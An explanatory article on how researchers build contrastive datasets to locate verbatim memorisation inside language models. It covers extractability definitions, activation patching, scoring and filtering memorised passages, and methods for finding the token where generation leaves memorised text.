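# Contrastive Datasets for Locating Memorised Text in Language Models

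## What it means to locate memorisation by comparison

Large language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. This can expose private data or copyrighted work, and people who want to remove it from a trained model would like to know which parts of the model are responsible. Contrastive datasets help locate those parts. Each entry pairs an input that the model continues from memory with one that it does not, and the two should be alike in every other way that matters. Any difference in the model's internal activity between the two inputs may then be involved in memorisation.

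In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. The Pile contains a newsletter sign-up notice that starts "headlines out of Washington never seem to slow". Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the first 50 tokens of the notice, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly, including the name of the magazine and the small print about spam protection. Locating this memorisation means finding which parts of the model were responsible for reproducing the text.

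A model's activations, the numbers its components compute on the way to an output, reflect everything the model does with a piece of English, including keeping track of grammar, recognising promotional copy and registering the end of a sentence. The model would do most of the same work on a notice it had never seen, so recording its activations is not enough to locate memorisation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this point with a much shorter text in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect that the sentence is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. The activations alone do not show which of these facts is relevant to the researcher's question.

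Ordinary language processing can predict a measurable share of the tokens in a memorised passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that a model had learned to reproduce. A nearly identical model that had never seen the passages predicted about a quarter of those tokens correctly. The share is probably higher for natural prose, because some of the passages were shuffled tokens, where ordinary prediction helps little.

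Switching off parts of the model does not avoid the problem. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 attention heads (components explained below) at random. With 32-token prompts, the number of training passages that the model reproduced fell from 5,540 to 330. But its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 10 to 147. The model stopped reproducing most of the passages because it had lost most of its ability to predict English. This is apparent only from comparing the effect of the same intervention on text where memorisation is not at issue.

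### Logits, components and the definition of memorised text

In the newsletter case, the 50 tokens supplied to the model are the prefix, and the 50 that follow them in the source text are the continuation. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

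Most work in this field rests on a definition from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if two things hold. The training data must contain *s* directly after some *k*-token prefix *p*, and the model must output *s* when it receives *p* and decodes greedily. Their example is a training set that includes "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model answers the first four words with the number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Writing $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$, the second condition is

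$$s_t = \arg\max_v \; z_v(p, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

for every token $s_t$ of the string. One miss anywhere and the string fails.

For contrastive pairs, memorised text is training text whose continuation the model reproduces token for token from the preceding *k* tokens. Non-memorised text is any text that the model does not reproduce in this way, whether or not it was in the training data. Which text counts as memorised therefore depends on *k*. In the evaluation set that Carlini and colleagues used, a model with 6 billion parameters reproduced 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* that some researchers call this kind of memorisation "discoverable" and keep "extractable" for text that a person can draw out without access to the training data.

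A language model computes logits from the prefix through a stack of layers. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer, which is a small feed-forward network. Every token position has a running vector called the residual stream. The attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and the MLP layer transforms the information at a single position. Both add their results to the residual stream, and the final sum determines the logits. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can replace the output of one head or one MLP layer and leave the others' direct contributions in place.

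### Patching between two sentences

Activation patching makes that replacement with values from another input. Suppose the question is how a model gets from "The Colosseum is in" to "Rome". A suitable partner is "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris" and differs only in the landmark. The experiment takes three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026), a version of the technique for non-experts, lays out for a similar pair:

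1. Run the model on the Louvre sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence and note the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer at one position, with the saved value from the Louvre run.

If the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" drops in the third run, the overwritten activation helped to distinguish the two landmarks. The researcher then repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda favour this logit difference because it is unaffected by components that raise both cities' logits equally. However, a patch that simply damages the model also changes the difference, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

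The choice of partner sentence determines what the experiment can find. If "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaces the Louvre sentence, patching locates the components that register the language. If both sentences are about the Colosseum, but one breaks off before the name of its city and the other before the name of its country, patching locates the components that select which fact about the building to recall. The comparison cannot reveal anything the two sentences share. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the point strongly, saying that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

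Patching can run in either direction. Here the Colosseum sentence is the clean input and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted one. Noising, used in the steps above, puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary for the answer "Rome". Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether restoring a single activation is enough to make the model answer "Rome".

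Noising and denoising can give different results, as an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by producing a high logit for "Prize". The corrupted inputs are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are all necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient. Restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but the neuron's saved output already reflects both words and the head's copying. Successful denoising late in the network is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour originates there.

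Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two heads is enough to produce the output, noising one of them changes nothing. Real models have such backups, which compensated for about 70% of the lost effect in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. An unchanged output may mean that the patched component needed a partner or had a substitute, so *PatchLens* is too quick to treat it as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere.

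Patching one component at a time yields a list of parts. A circuit is a small set of connections between such parts that together carry out the behaviour, such as the path from "Nobel" through the head and the neuron to "Prize". To test a proposed circuit, researchers noise everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is sufficient on those inputs. A smaller circuit might also be sufficient, and most authors don't claim to have found the smallest one.

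### Why memorised text is hard to pair

Researchers developed these methods on tasks where pairs are easy to produce. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses templates of the form "A and B went to [place], B gave [object] to", where the right answer is A. Changing the second B to a third name, C, removes the repetition that identifies A as the answer. A script can fill in names and places indefinitely. The corrupted prompts in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also keep the number of tokens constant, so that each patched value goes into the matching position. The experimenter knows the cue, the right answer and the wrong answer before running the experiment.

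The newsletter notice has no slot to fill and no natural wrong answer to compare with the right one, since it could have continued in many ways. Stoehr and colleagues looked for cues by replacing the tokens of a prefix one at a time with random ones. In one memorised paragraph, after they changed the word "email", about 20 tokens before the generated part, 45 of the 50 generated tokens no longer matched the original. A small edit can therefore break the reproduction, but the sensitive token varies between paragraphs and has to be found by trial. A random token also spoils the sentence, so the two inputs differ in fluency as well as in memorisation. Using a separate passage that the model does not reproduce avoids this problem but introduces differences in topic and vocabulary.

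In the first circuit study of memorisation, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) say that earlier circuit work kept to small, well-defined tasks because of this difficulty. Another way to avoid it is to hold the text fixed and vary the model, comparing one that saw the passage in training with a nearly identical model that did not.

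### Membership, reproduction and location

Discussions of memorisation often merge three questions: whether the text was in the training data, whether the model can reproduce it, and where in the model the reproduction happens. Answering one does not answer the others.

A model's failure to reproduce a text does not show that the text was absent from its training data, because models fail to reproduce most members, the texts they were trained on. Stoehr and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 125M on 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile, its training data. The model reproduced the full continuation for 442 of them and went wrong within the first eleven tokens for 12,422. Models can also fail to reproduce repeated passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) includes a control group of passages that occur more than five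 times in the training data but that the final model does not reproduce.

Successful completion is better evidence of membership, but only for long and distinctive text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models, deleted the sequences those models could complete from the training data, and trained new models from scratch in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure was about 1%. Many of the sequences they still completed had near-duplicates left in the data, and others were predictable, such as counting sequences.

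Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object that near-duplicates are members for practical purposes. They compared Wikipedia passages from before and after the training cutoff of the model OLMo 2 32B, always with a 50-token prefix:

| Length of continuation | Reproduced, passages in training data | False-positive rate from later passages |
|---|---|---|
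| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The 0.04% comes from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. Much of the dispute with Liu and colleagues is about when two texts count as the same, and neither side's results support inferring from a short or formulaic match that a text was in the training data. Matches in code need particular care. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost verbatim, but the reference model also completed 1.2% of them that closely.

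Getting a model to reproduce a whole book does not show where in its weights the book is stored. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words. The weights must encode the book in some form, since the model has no other source for it, but that would be equally true if the book were spread over all of them.

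Studies that try to locate memorisation disagree. Stoehr and colleagues found it spread over many components of GPT-Neo 125M, with one attention head in a low layer standing out. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suppressed memorisation by removing either of two sets of heads, and concluded that no narrow group is critical. Huang and colleagues found no single internal state that encodes a whole passage. Some tokens in the passage depended instead on nearby syntax, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes a discrepancy between work that points to the early layers and a result in which deactivating attention in the highest layers reduced memorisation.

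Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "where". A component can store the text, trigger its retrieval or pass information along. Patching changes activations during a run, so it gives direct evidence about triggering and transmission but only indirect evidence about storage.

The difference between membership and reproduction also affects the choice of non-memorised text for a comparison. Eichin and colleagues and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro both take this text from the training data. If it came from elsewhere, the two sides would differ in whether the model had seen the text as well as in whether it reproduces it, and researchers could mistake a component that merely responds to familiar text for one that reproduces it.

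## Deciding which texts count as memorised

The definition of memorised text is all or nothing, but passages that don't meet it vary in how close they come. A model may get the first token of a continuation wrong, or it may reproduce 49 tokens out of 50. To build two sets for comparison, researchers therefore score every passage and choose which scores count as memorised, which count as non-memorised, and which to leave out.

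### Two scores that can disagree

Stoehr and colleagues use exact match, or EM, which is the number of tokens that greedy decoding gets right before its first mistake. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, use the share of tokens that match, position by position, wherever the mistakes fall. If the source text continues with $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ and the model generates $g_1, \ldots, g_N$, then

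$$\text{EM} = \max\{m : g_i = s_i \text{ for all } i \le m\}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g_i = s_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A memorised text has an EM of $N$ and a share of 1, so the scores agree at the top.

EM and the share of matching tokens can differ widely when a continuation contains a mistake. Suppose a model generates a 50-token continuation with a single mistake, at token 12. The EM is 11, because it counts only the tokens before the first mistake, while the share of matching tokens is 49/50, or 0.98. A passage can therefore look barely memorised by EM even though the model reproduced nearly all of it.

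The share of matching tokens can overstate memorisation. In an invented example from Biderman and colleagues, a medical record continues "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States" and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". The share is 0.7 even though the first name, sex and country are all wrong, while the EM is 0.

The share can also understate memorisation, because it compares the model's output with the source position by position. Stoehr and colleagues changed one token in the prefix of a newsletter notice from *The Nation*. The model then wrote "03" where the original has "three actions", and reproduced the rest of the notice word for word. Because one word had replaced two, the later words were out of position and hardly any would count as matches. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, handles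 this case better. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts a greedy continuation as a success if its distance from the source is at most a chosen tolerance ε, where ε = 0 is the strict definition. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits in their near-verbatim measurements. Near-verbatim passages do not belong on either side of a contrastive pair.

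EM is easier to compute than the share because it doesn't require generating text. Until the first mistake, the generated text and the source text are identical, so a researcher can feed in the whole passage once and look for the first position where the source token does not have the highest logit. To compute the share, the researcher has to generate the text, because after a mistake the model continues from its own wrong token.

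### Cut-offs and prefix length

Stoehr and colleagues began with 100-token passages that Carlini and colleagues had compiled from the Pile, with a count of how often each one occurs. Filtering left 13,450 passages, the most frequent of which occurs 40,382 times. They gave GPT-Neo 125M the first 50 tokens of each passage and sorted the passages by EM on the next 50.

| EM | Passages | Share of total | Use |
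|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 442 | 3.3% | Memorised |
| 11 to 49 | 586 | 4.4% | Left out |
| 0 to 10 | 12,422 | 92.4% | Non-memorised |

A caption in their appendix gives the non-memorised range as 0 to 50. This looks like a mistake, but anyone who reuses the data should check which range the files contain.

Few passages fall in the middle range in other models too. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, computed the share of matching tokens for 20 models from six families. Most passages scored low, with a sharp spike at 1. Leaving out the middle therefore discards little data, but it makes the contrast look cleaner than it is. Stoehr and colleagues also examined gradients, which measure how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a passage. The pattern of gradients across the layers changed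 smoothly from non-memorised passages through the middle range to memorised ones. A component that differs between the two extremes may therefore vary gradually with how well the model predicts the text, rather than switching on only when the model recites it.

The lower cut-off also has a weakness. If the single mistake in the worked example came at token 8, the EM would be 7 and the passage would join the non-memorised set, even though the model reproduced 98% of it. Checking the share as well would catch this. Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule, calling a sequence unmemorised only if its share is 0. This excludes near-complete reproductions, but it also excludes any passage where the model got even one token right by chance, such as a comma. The remaining passages are therefore probably harder to predict than ordinary text.

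Stoehr and colleagues considered splitting the passages by negative log-likelihood instead, which is low when the model gives the source tokens high probability. The two splits overlapped heavily, but the likelihood split was less diverse and contained even more code. They suggest that code has fewer plausible next tokens, which would raise the probability of the correct token even in passages the model had not memorised.

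Whether a passage counts as memorised depends on the prefix length. A passage that needs 40 tokens of context counts with the 50-token prefix that Stoehr and colleagues use, but not with the 32-token prefix that Biderman and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use. Both sides of a comparison therefore need the same prefix length, and studies that use different lengths cover different sets of text. A long prefix may also contain tokens that the model doesn't need. Chen and colleagues looked for the shortest context that still produced the whole memorised continuation. They found that 16 or fewer of the original 32 tokens were often enough for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, and for the code model StarCoder. Differences in the unneeded tokens can still show up in the activations.

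Continuation length also matters. Models can sometimes reproduce short continuations of text they haven't seen, so Cooper and colleagues subtracted the success rate on unseen text from the rate on training text. With a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they found memorisation in 2.64% of Wikipedia passages using 50-token continuations and in 1.06% using 10-token ones, although the raw success rate was higher for the 10-token continuations.

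### Filters and what they leave behind

Without filtering, boilerplate would dominate the memorised side. Stoehr and colleagues removed every passage that contained a variant of any of ten words unusually common in their source set: "TripAdvisor", "href", "license", "copyright", "software", "manuscript", "submission", "distribution", "disclaimed" and "limited". They also removed passages in which fewer than half of the tokens were distinct. Most of these passages were largely white space.

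These filters are crude. "Limited" and "distribution" often occur in ordinary prose, and much web code contains none of the ten words. Of the five memorised passages the researchers print as representative, two are code from web pages, two are newsletter notices and one is a baseball trademark notice. *Guess or Recall?* reports that 54% of the samples in their dataset are code.

A common problem is that much memorised text is code. Chen and colleagues took 300,000 sequences from each domain of the training data and classified those that the models had memorised. For the largest Pythia model, 74% were code or other text with a strict grammar, 17% were semi-structured text such as legal documents, and 9% were free prose. These percentages depend on sampling the domains equally, but they suggest that a memorised set will consist mostly of code unless the researcher prevents it. Eichin and colleagues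 removed all code and any passages with repeating subsequences.

### Reproduction without memory

A text can pass all these filters and still not be memorised in the sense that matters for locating memory. Huang and colleagues sampled texts from which Pythia 6.9B reproduced at least 32 tokens when given a prefix of at most 32. Of these texts, 94% occurred at least once per five million training examples. They read the remaining 6%, which the model seemed to have learned from very few exposures, and sorted them into four types.

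| Type | Share | Why the model can continue it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prefix supplies the variable part of a standard form | Java code that reads and sets a value called "ExternalMembershipManager", a name given in the prefix |
| Variation | 21% | The text differs in spacing, punctuation or wording from other copies | A psalm with verse numbers, from "Thou shalt tread upon the lion and adder" |
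| Induction | 17% | The text repeats or counts | A table in which every number rises by one from row to row |
| Composition | 8% | Common pieces combine by a rule that the prefix makes clear | A list that spells out medical abbreviations, "AST" and then "ALT" |

As a test, the researchers used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A checkpoint saved before the passage appeared in the training data could already produce it or a close variant. The reason depends on the type of passage. The model has almost certainly memorised the psalm, but from many copies that an exact search does not count as the same text. It can produce the numbered table without having memorised it.

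Huang and colleagues also directly tested what a model memorises from a single exposure. They continued training for 200 steps with one new passage inserted in the first batch, and repeated this for 16 passages. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9B model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. Larger batches weakened the effect, and the original training used batches of 1,024. A model of this size is therefore very unlikely to learn a 32-token continuation of arbitrary text from one exposure.

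### Recited, reconstructed, recollected

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, proposed a division of memorised text that partly anticipates these findings. It applies to text that a Pythia model reproduces for 32 tokens from a 32-token prefix:

- Recited text has at least six duplicates in the training data. Software licences and Bible verses are typical.
- Reconstructed text has fewer duplicates and follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, such as "Go Go Go" or a numbered list of codes.
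- Recollected text is everything else.

The threshold is six duplicates because the perplexity gap between memorised and non-memorised text is widest there. Low perplexity is a good sign of memorisation for rare text, but the gap almost disappears for heavily duplicated text. Recitation makes up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.5% of memorised text in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

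Researchers disagree about whether recollection is a real category. Huang and colleagues' annotation suggests that much of it consists of templates too complicated for the pattern rules, or common text in an uncommon form. Prashanth and colleagues considered a version of the second explanation, in which a rare token sequence is a common string split into tokens differently. They rejected it because rare sequences with many near-copies were no more likely to be memorised, and sometimes less. They suspect that the model learns the small differences between, say, two translations of a liturgical text. Their evidence is a correlation across the finished models. The earlier checkpoints are more direct evidence, but some of them produced only a close variant, so the model may have learned the exact wording later.

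### Guessed and recalled

*Guess or Recall?* tested the three-part division against the models' attention weights, which record how strongly each token position draws on each earlier one. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to tell from these weights whether a passage was recited, reconstructed, recollected or non-memorised. They judged each division by its lowest-scoring category, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a category that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. Recollected text scored lowest, at 64.7%. The classifiers labelled two thirds of the recollected samples correctly and mistook 18% for reconstructed text.

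Out of 54 candidate divisions, the best had only three categories: non-memorised, guessed and recalled. Its worst category scored 89.0%. A memorised passage counts as guessed if it follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, or if its continuation overlaps with its prefix by a ROUGE score of at least 0.5, based on either their longest common sequence of words or their shared three-word runs. All other memorised text counts as recalled. One guessed passage is a build file that lists one near-identical software path after another. It has five duplicates, so it counts as recollected under the older rules. A news article about the Germanwings crash, with 783 duplicates, is recalled.

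The gap between 64.7% and 89.0% overstates the improvement, since three categories are easier to tell apart than four. Rescaled so that chance is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, the scores are 53% and 84%. Most of the gain also comes from no longer separating text by its number of duplicates, since a division that made only this change and kept the old pattern rules scored 87.7%. There is also some circularity, because attention tends to run between matching tokens when a continuation repeats its prefix, so a category defined by repetition should be easy to recognise from attention weights. The classifiers did not use the MLP layers, where the remaining kinds of text might differ.

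Duplication may still matter despite this result. Eichin and colleagues found that, during training, updates from other data tend to erase recited passages but leave recollected ones largely unaffected. Passages learned in different ways can still look alike in the attention weights when the finished model produces them.

Separating guessed text from recalled text matters more for locating memorisation than what the categories are called. In the largest Pythia model, the classifiers recognised guessed text mainly from the lower layers and recalled text mainly from the last ones. *Guess or Recall?* suggests that the low-layer head found by Stoehr and colleagues reflects the regular syntax of all the code in their data. Nobody has shown this by switching off heads separately for each type of text, but a memorised set that mixes the two types could easily lead researchers to a location that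 holds for only one of them.

### A published list that did not fully reproduce

Biderman and colleagues published lists of the sequences that each Pythia model memorised. Prashanth and colleagues, Eichin and colleagues, and *Guess or Recall?* all use these lists. When Eichin and colleagues reran the models on a sample of the sequences, they could not confirm the 32-token reproduction for about 10 to 20% of them, across model sizes. Prashanth and colleagues had already set aside the list for the 160-million-parameter model because it behaved like an outlier, possibly due to a bug.

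Only a small fraction of tokens failed in the re-check, and Eichin and colleagues think small numerical differences in hardware and software are the likely cause. They can change which token ranks first when two logits are nearly equal, and one changed token makes the whole sequence fail. If each token independently had a 99.5% chance of coming out the same, a 32-token continuation would be reproduced in full with probability $0.995^{32} \approx 0.85$, so about 15% of the list would fail.

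Some memorised passages are much closer than others to failing exact reproduction. Stoehr and colleagues give negative log-likelihoods for two examples that both have an EM of 50. These work out at an average probability per token of about 77% for the baseball notice and 34% for the newsletter about Washington headlines. Eichin and colleagues question whether strict reproduction is a robust definition of memorisation. It remains usable for contrastive pairs, as long as researchers test each passage on their own set-up and do not put those that fail in the non-memorised set.

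### Checking the memorised side

The following steps turn a list of candidates into a memorised set.

1. **Reproduce each passage again.** Use the model version, numerical precision and hardware planned for the patching experiment, and keep only complete matches. Record the gap between the two highest logits at every position, and drop passages in which a gap is small enough for rounding to close.
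2. **Shorten the prefix.** Record how few tokens still produce the whole continuation. A trimming algorithm, described in the next section, does this systematically.
3. **Look for the continuation in the prefix.** Mark repeating and counting patterns, high ROUGE overlap and code. Then read a sample by eye, because rules of this kind miss templates such as the Java example.
4. **Count the copies.** Include versions that differ in spacing, punctuation or a few words. The counts are also necessary for building control groups with matching duplication.
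5. **Try a model that has not seen the passage.** An earlier checkpoint will do if the order of the training data is known. If it produces the passage and step 4 found no earlier copies or variants, treat the passage as guessed.
6. **Measure how often unseen text passes.** Cooper and colleagues collect similar passages from after the training cutoff and compute the probability that the model generates each continuation. With 999 such passages and a false-positive rate of 1%, a candidate must score above the tenth-highest of them. The unseen passages need checking too: a recent *Hunger Games* novel, used as unseen text, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".
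7. **Keep guessed and recalled text apart.** Run the localisation on each group separately, and report how many passages each step removed.

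## Finding the token where generation leaves the memorised text

A patching experiment needs a position as well as a passage. At many positions in a memorised continuation, the source token is so much more probable than the others that there is no real alternative to compare it with. A position is more useful when the choice of token there determines whether the rest of the passage follows. Lasy and colleagues call this a divergence point. They find it by taking a prefix that makes the model reproduce a passage and removing tokens until the model no longer reproduces it.

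### Trimming the prefix

The researchers divided the Wikipedia part of the Pile into about 16 million passages, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. GPT-Neo 125M reproduced the whole continuation for 4,047 of them, or about one in 4,000. For each of these, they shortened the prefix until the BLEU score between the generated text and the source fell below a threshold.

BLEU comes from research on machine translation and compares two texts by the short runs of tokens they share. In its usual form,

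$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of $n$-token runs in the generated text that also occur in the source. The full definition also penalises output that is shorter than the source, which makes no difference when both are 50 tokens long.

Lasy and colleagues chose BLEU because it is less sensitive to small variations than exact matching. A 50-token continuation whose only mistake is at token 12 has an exact match of 11 tokens but a BLEU of about 0.95. BLEU also tolerates shifts in position, so the newsletter notice in which the model wrote "03" for "three actions" would keep a high score.

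The paper doesn't say which end of the prefix loses tokens, but its examples make it fairly clear that they are removed from the right. One shortened prefix reads "Kim Woon-sung (born) is a South Korean fencer". The next token in the source is a full stop, but the model gives "who" a higher probability. The prefix opens with the person's name, as a Wikipedia article does, and stops in the middle of a sentence. Removing tokens from the left would have kept the end of the prefix fixed, so the next source token would always have been the first token of the original continuation.

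It is less clear how they applied the threshold of 0.3. The search might stop when BLEU falls below 0.3, or when it has dropped by more than 0.3 from its starting value of 1, to below 0.7. If one run of 25 generated tokens matches the source and the other 25 tokens match nothing, BLEU is about 0.48, which counts as a departure under the second rule but not under the first. Lasy and colleagues have published their code, and anyone who reuses their pairs should check which rule it applies.

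The pseudocode below uses the first rule. It removes one token at a time and scores 50 generated tokens, although the paper doesn't specify either number.

```
find_divergence_point(source, threshold = 0.3):
    for k = 49 down to 1:
        prefix    = first k tokens of source
        expected  = next 50 tokens of source
        generated = 50 tokens decoded greedily from prefix
        if BLEU(generated, expected) < threshold:
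            return k + 1
    return "none found"
```

One of the memorised passages is about a Polish weightlifter called Marek. The last two steps of the search go as follows:

1. The prefix ends "is a Polish weightlifter." and the model continues with "He", as the source does. The overlap is still high, so the search removes the full stop.
2. The prefix now ends "is a Polish weightlifter". The source has a full stop next, but the model's top token is "who". The generated text leaves the source, BLEU falls past the threshold and the search stops.

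The full stop is the divergence point. The model returns to the memorised text if the experimenter adds the full stop back, and continues with "competed" if the experimenter adds "who" instead.

The paper gives no BLEU score for this passage, but it gives one for a biography of Franz Beckert. The shortened prefix ends with the 1936 Summer Olympics. In the source, the article's references come next, but the model writes that Beckert was born in Berlin. This continuation has a BLEU of 0.02 against the source, and a fall from 1 to 0.02 counts as a departure under either rule.

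Each trimmed prefix is one token short of the memorised path. Lasy and colleagues call these prefixes "Potentially Memorized" contexts and build their contrastive pairs from them.

### A shortcut for exact matching

If exact matching replaces BLEU, no text needs to be generated. Suppose the model reproduces the rest of a passage from its first $k$ tokens, and token $k$ is then removed from the prefix. If the model's top choice is the removed token, greedy decoding restores the longer prefix and the rest follows as before. So as the prefix is shortened one token at a time, the first prefix that fails must fail at its first generated token.

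Writing the passage as $x_1, \ldots, x_{100}$, with the first 50 tokens as the prefix, the divergence point is

$$d = \max\{t \le 50 : \arg\max_v z_v(x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \ne x_t\}$$

The position $d$ is the last one in the prefix where the source token does not have the highest logit. A researcher can find it, like exact match, with a single pass over the passage. The model reproduces the rest of the passage when given the first $d$ tokens, but gets the next token wrong when given only the first $d - 1$.

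BLEU gives a different answer only when the model leaves the source and then returns to it. If the model had written "who competed" where the source has ". He competed", and had then followed the source word for word, BLEU would be about 0.96 and the search would continue to an earlier token. Ignoring a small change of wording makes sense for finding when the model settles on the content of a passage. It is less suitable for patching, which usually compares the logits of two tokens at one position. After passing over a small departure, the search could stop at a prefix where the model's top next token is still the memorised one, leaving no different token to compare it with.

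One result suggests that the published search was not fully strict. After Lasy and colleagues added the memorised token to the trimmed prefixes, the next source token ranked first in 97.35% of cases. With exact matching and one-token steps, this would be 100%, apart from numerical differences between runs, because the longer prefix would already have passed the matching test. Checking the top token at each divergence point would remove the few affected passages.

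### Replacing one token of the prefix

Trimming finds the point in the output where the model leaves the source. The random replacements that Stoehr and colleagues made in the prefix find the tokens in the input on which the reproduction depends. If $x^{(i)}$ is the prefix with token $i$ replaced, the effect of that token is

$$\Delta_i = \text{EM}(x) - \text{EM}(x^{(i)})$$

where EM is the exact match.

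In the newsletter notice about Washington headlines, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, lowered the exact match from 50 to 5. The model therefore generated five correct tokens and got the sixth wrong. The other 44 tokens were not necessarily wrong, as the "03" example shows. Reporting BLEU or edit distance as well would show how much of the memorised text the model still generated.

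In this passage, the token that mattered, "email", came about 25 tokens before generation left the memorised text. Patching at "email" would test whether the model detects the cue, while patching at the point of departure would test whether the cue's effect has reached that position. A component could matter at one position and be irrelevant at the other.

Stoehr and colleagues also averaged the drops over 50 memorised and 50 non-memorised passages. Replacing tokens near the end of the prefix had the largest effect. On average, a replacement disturbed the memorised passages less than the non-memorised ones. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a non-memorised continuation has alternatives that are almost as likely, so a small change to the prefix is enough to alter it. A large drop in a memorised passage is therefore more informative, because most replacements there have relatively little effect.

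A random token also disrupts the sentence, so the drop may come from that disruption rather than from the loss of the original word. Repeating the test with several replacements, including some close in meaning, would help distinguish the two effects.

### Comparing the probabilities of two models

Neither trimming nor replacement separates tokens that the model learned from the passage from tokens that any competent model would predict. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, address this by comparing the model under study, the target, with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same text. At each position they compute

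$$\omega_t = \log p_\text{target}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_\text{ref}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. A positive value means that the target gives the source token a higher probability than the reference does. The two models have to split text into tokens in the same way.

In an example from the paper, the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models expect "is" after "phone number", but only the target has learned the digits. Some illustrative probabilities show how the score treats the two kinds of token:

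| Token | Target | Reference | $\omega_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit of the phone number | 0.6 | 0.001 | $\ln 600 \approx 6.4$ |
| "is" | 0.9 | 0.85 | $\ln 1.06 \approx 0.06$ |

The target assigns a higher probability to "is" than to the digit, but the digit has by far the higher score, so choosing by probability alone would have picked the wrong token.

Zhang and colleagues measured the score at 1.72 million positions across twelve combinations of model and dataset. To see how concentrated it was, they set negative values to zero and added up the rest. The top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of this total, compared with 10% if the score had been evenly spread. Between 47% and 94% of positions had a positive value, but most of these values were small.

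The high values can also be scattered. For a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, unbroken runs of positive positions averaged 1.64 tokens, and 61% were a single token long. This suggests that exposure to a text helps the model at particular tokens, while ordinary prediction covers much of the text between them. The runs are not memorised spans, because a model can recite a long passage in which the reference model predicts many tokens equally well.

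The meaning of a high score depends on the reference model. For Pythia 2.8B, Zhang and colleagues used an earlier copy of the model, from step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. This copy had seen less of the evaluated text, but it had also learned much less English. A positive score may therefore reflect better grammar or general knowledge, and they accept that an isolated high value can come from legitimate learning. Even so, in text from the Pile, positions with a positive score were about 7.7 times as likely as the others to begin a 20-token verbatim continuation. Experiments with planted text, covered in a later section, test more directly whether the score tracks exposure.

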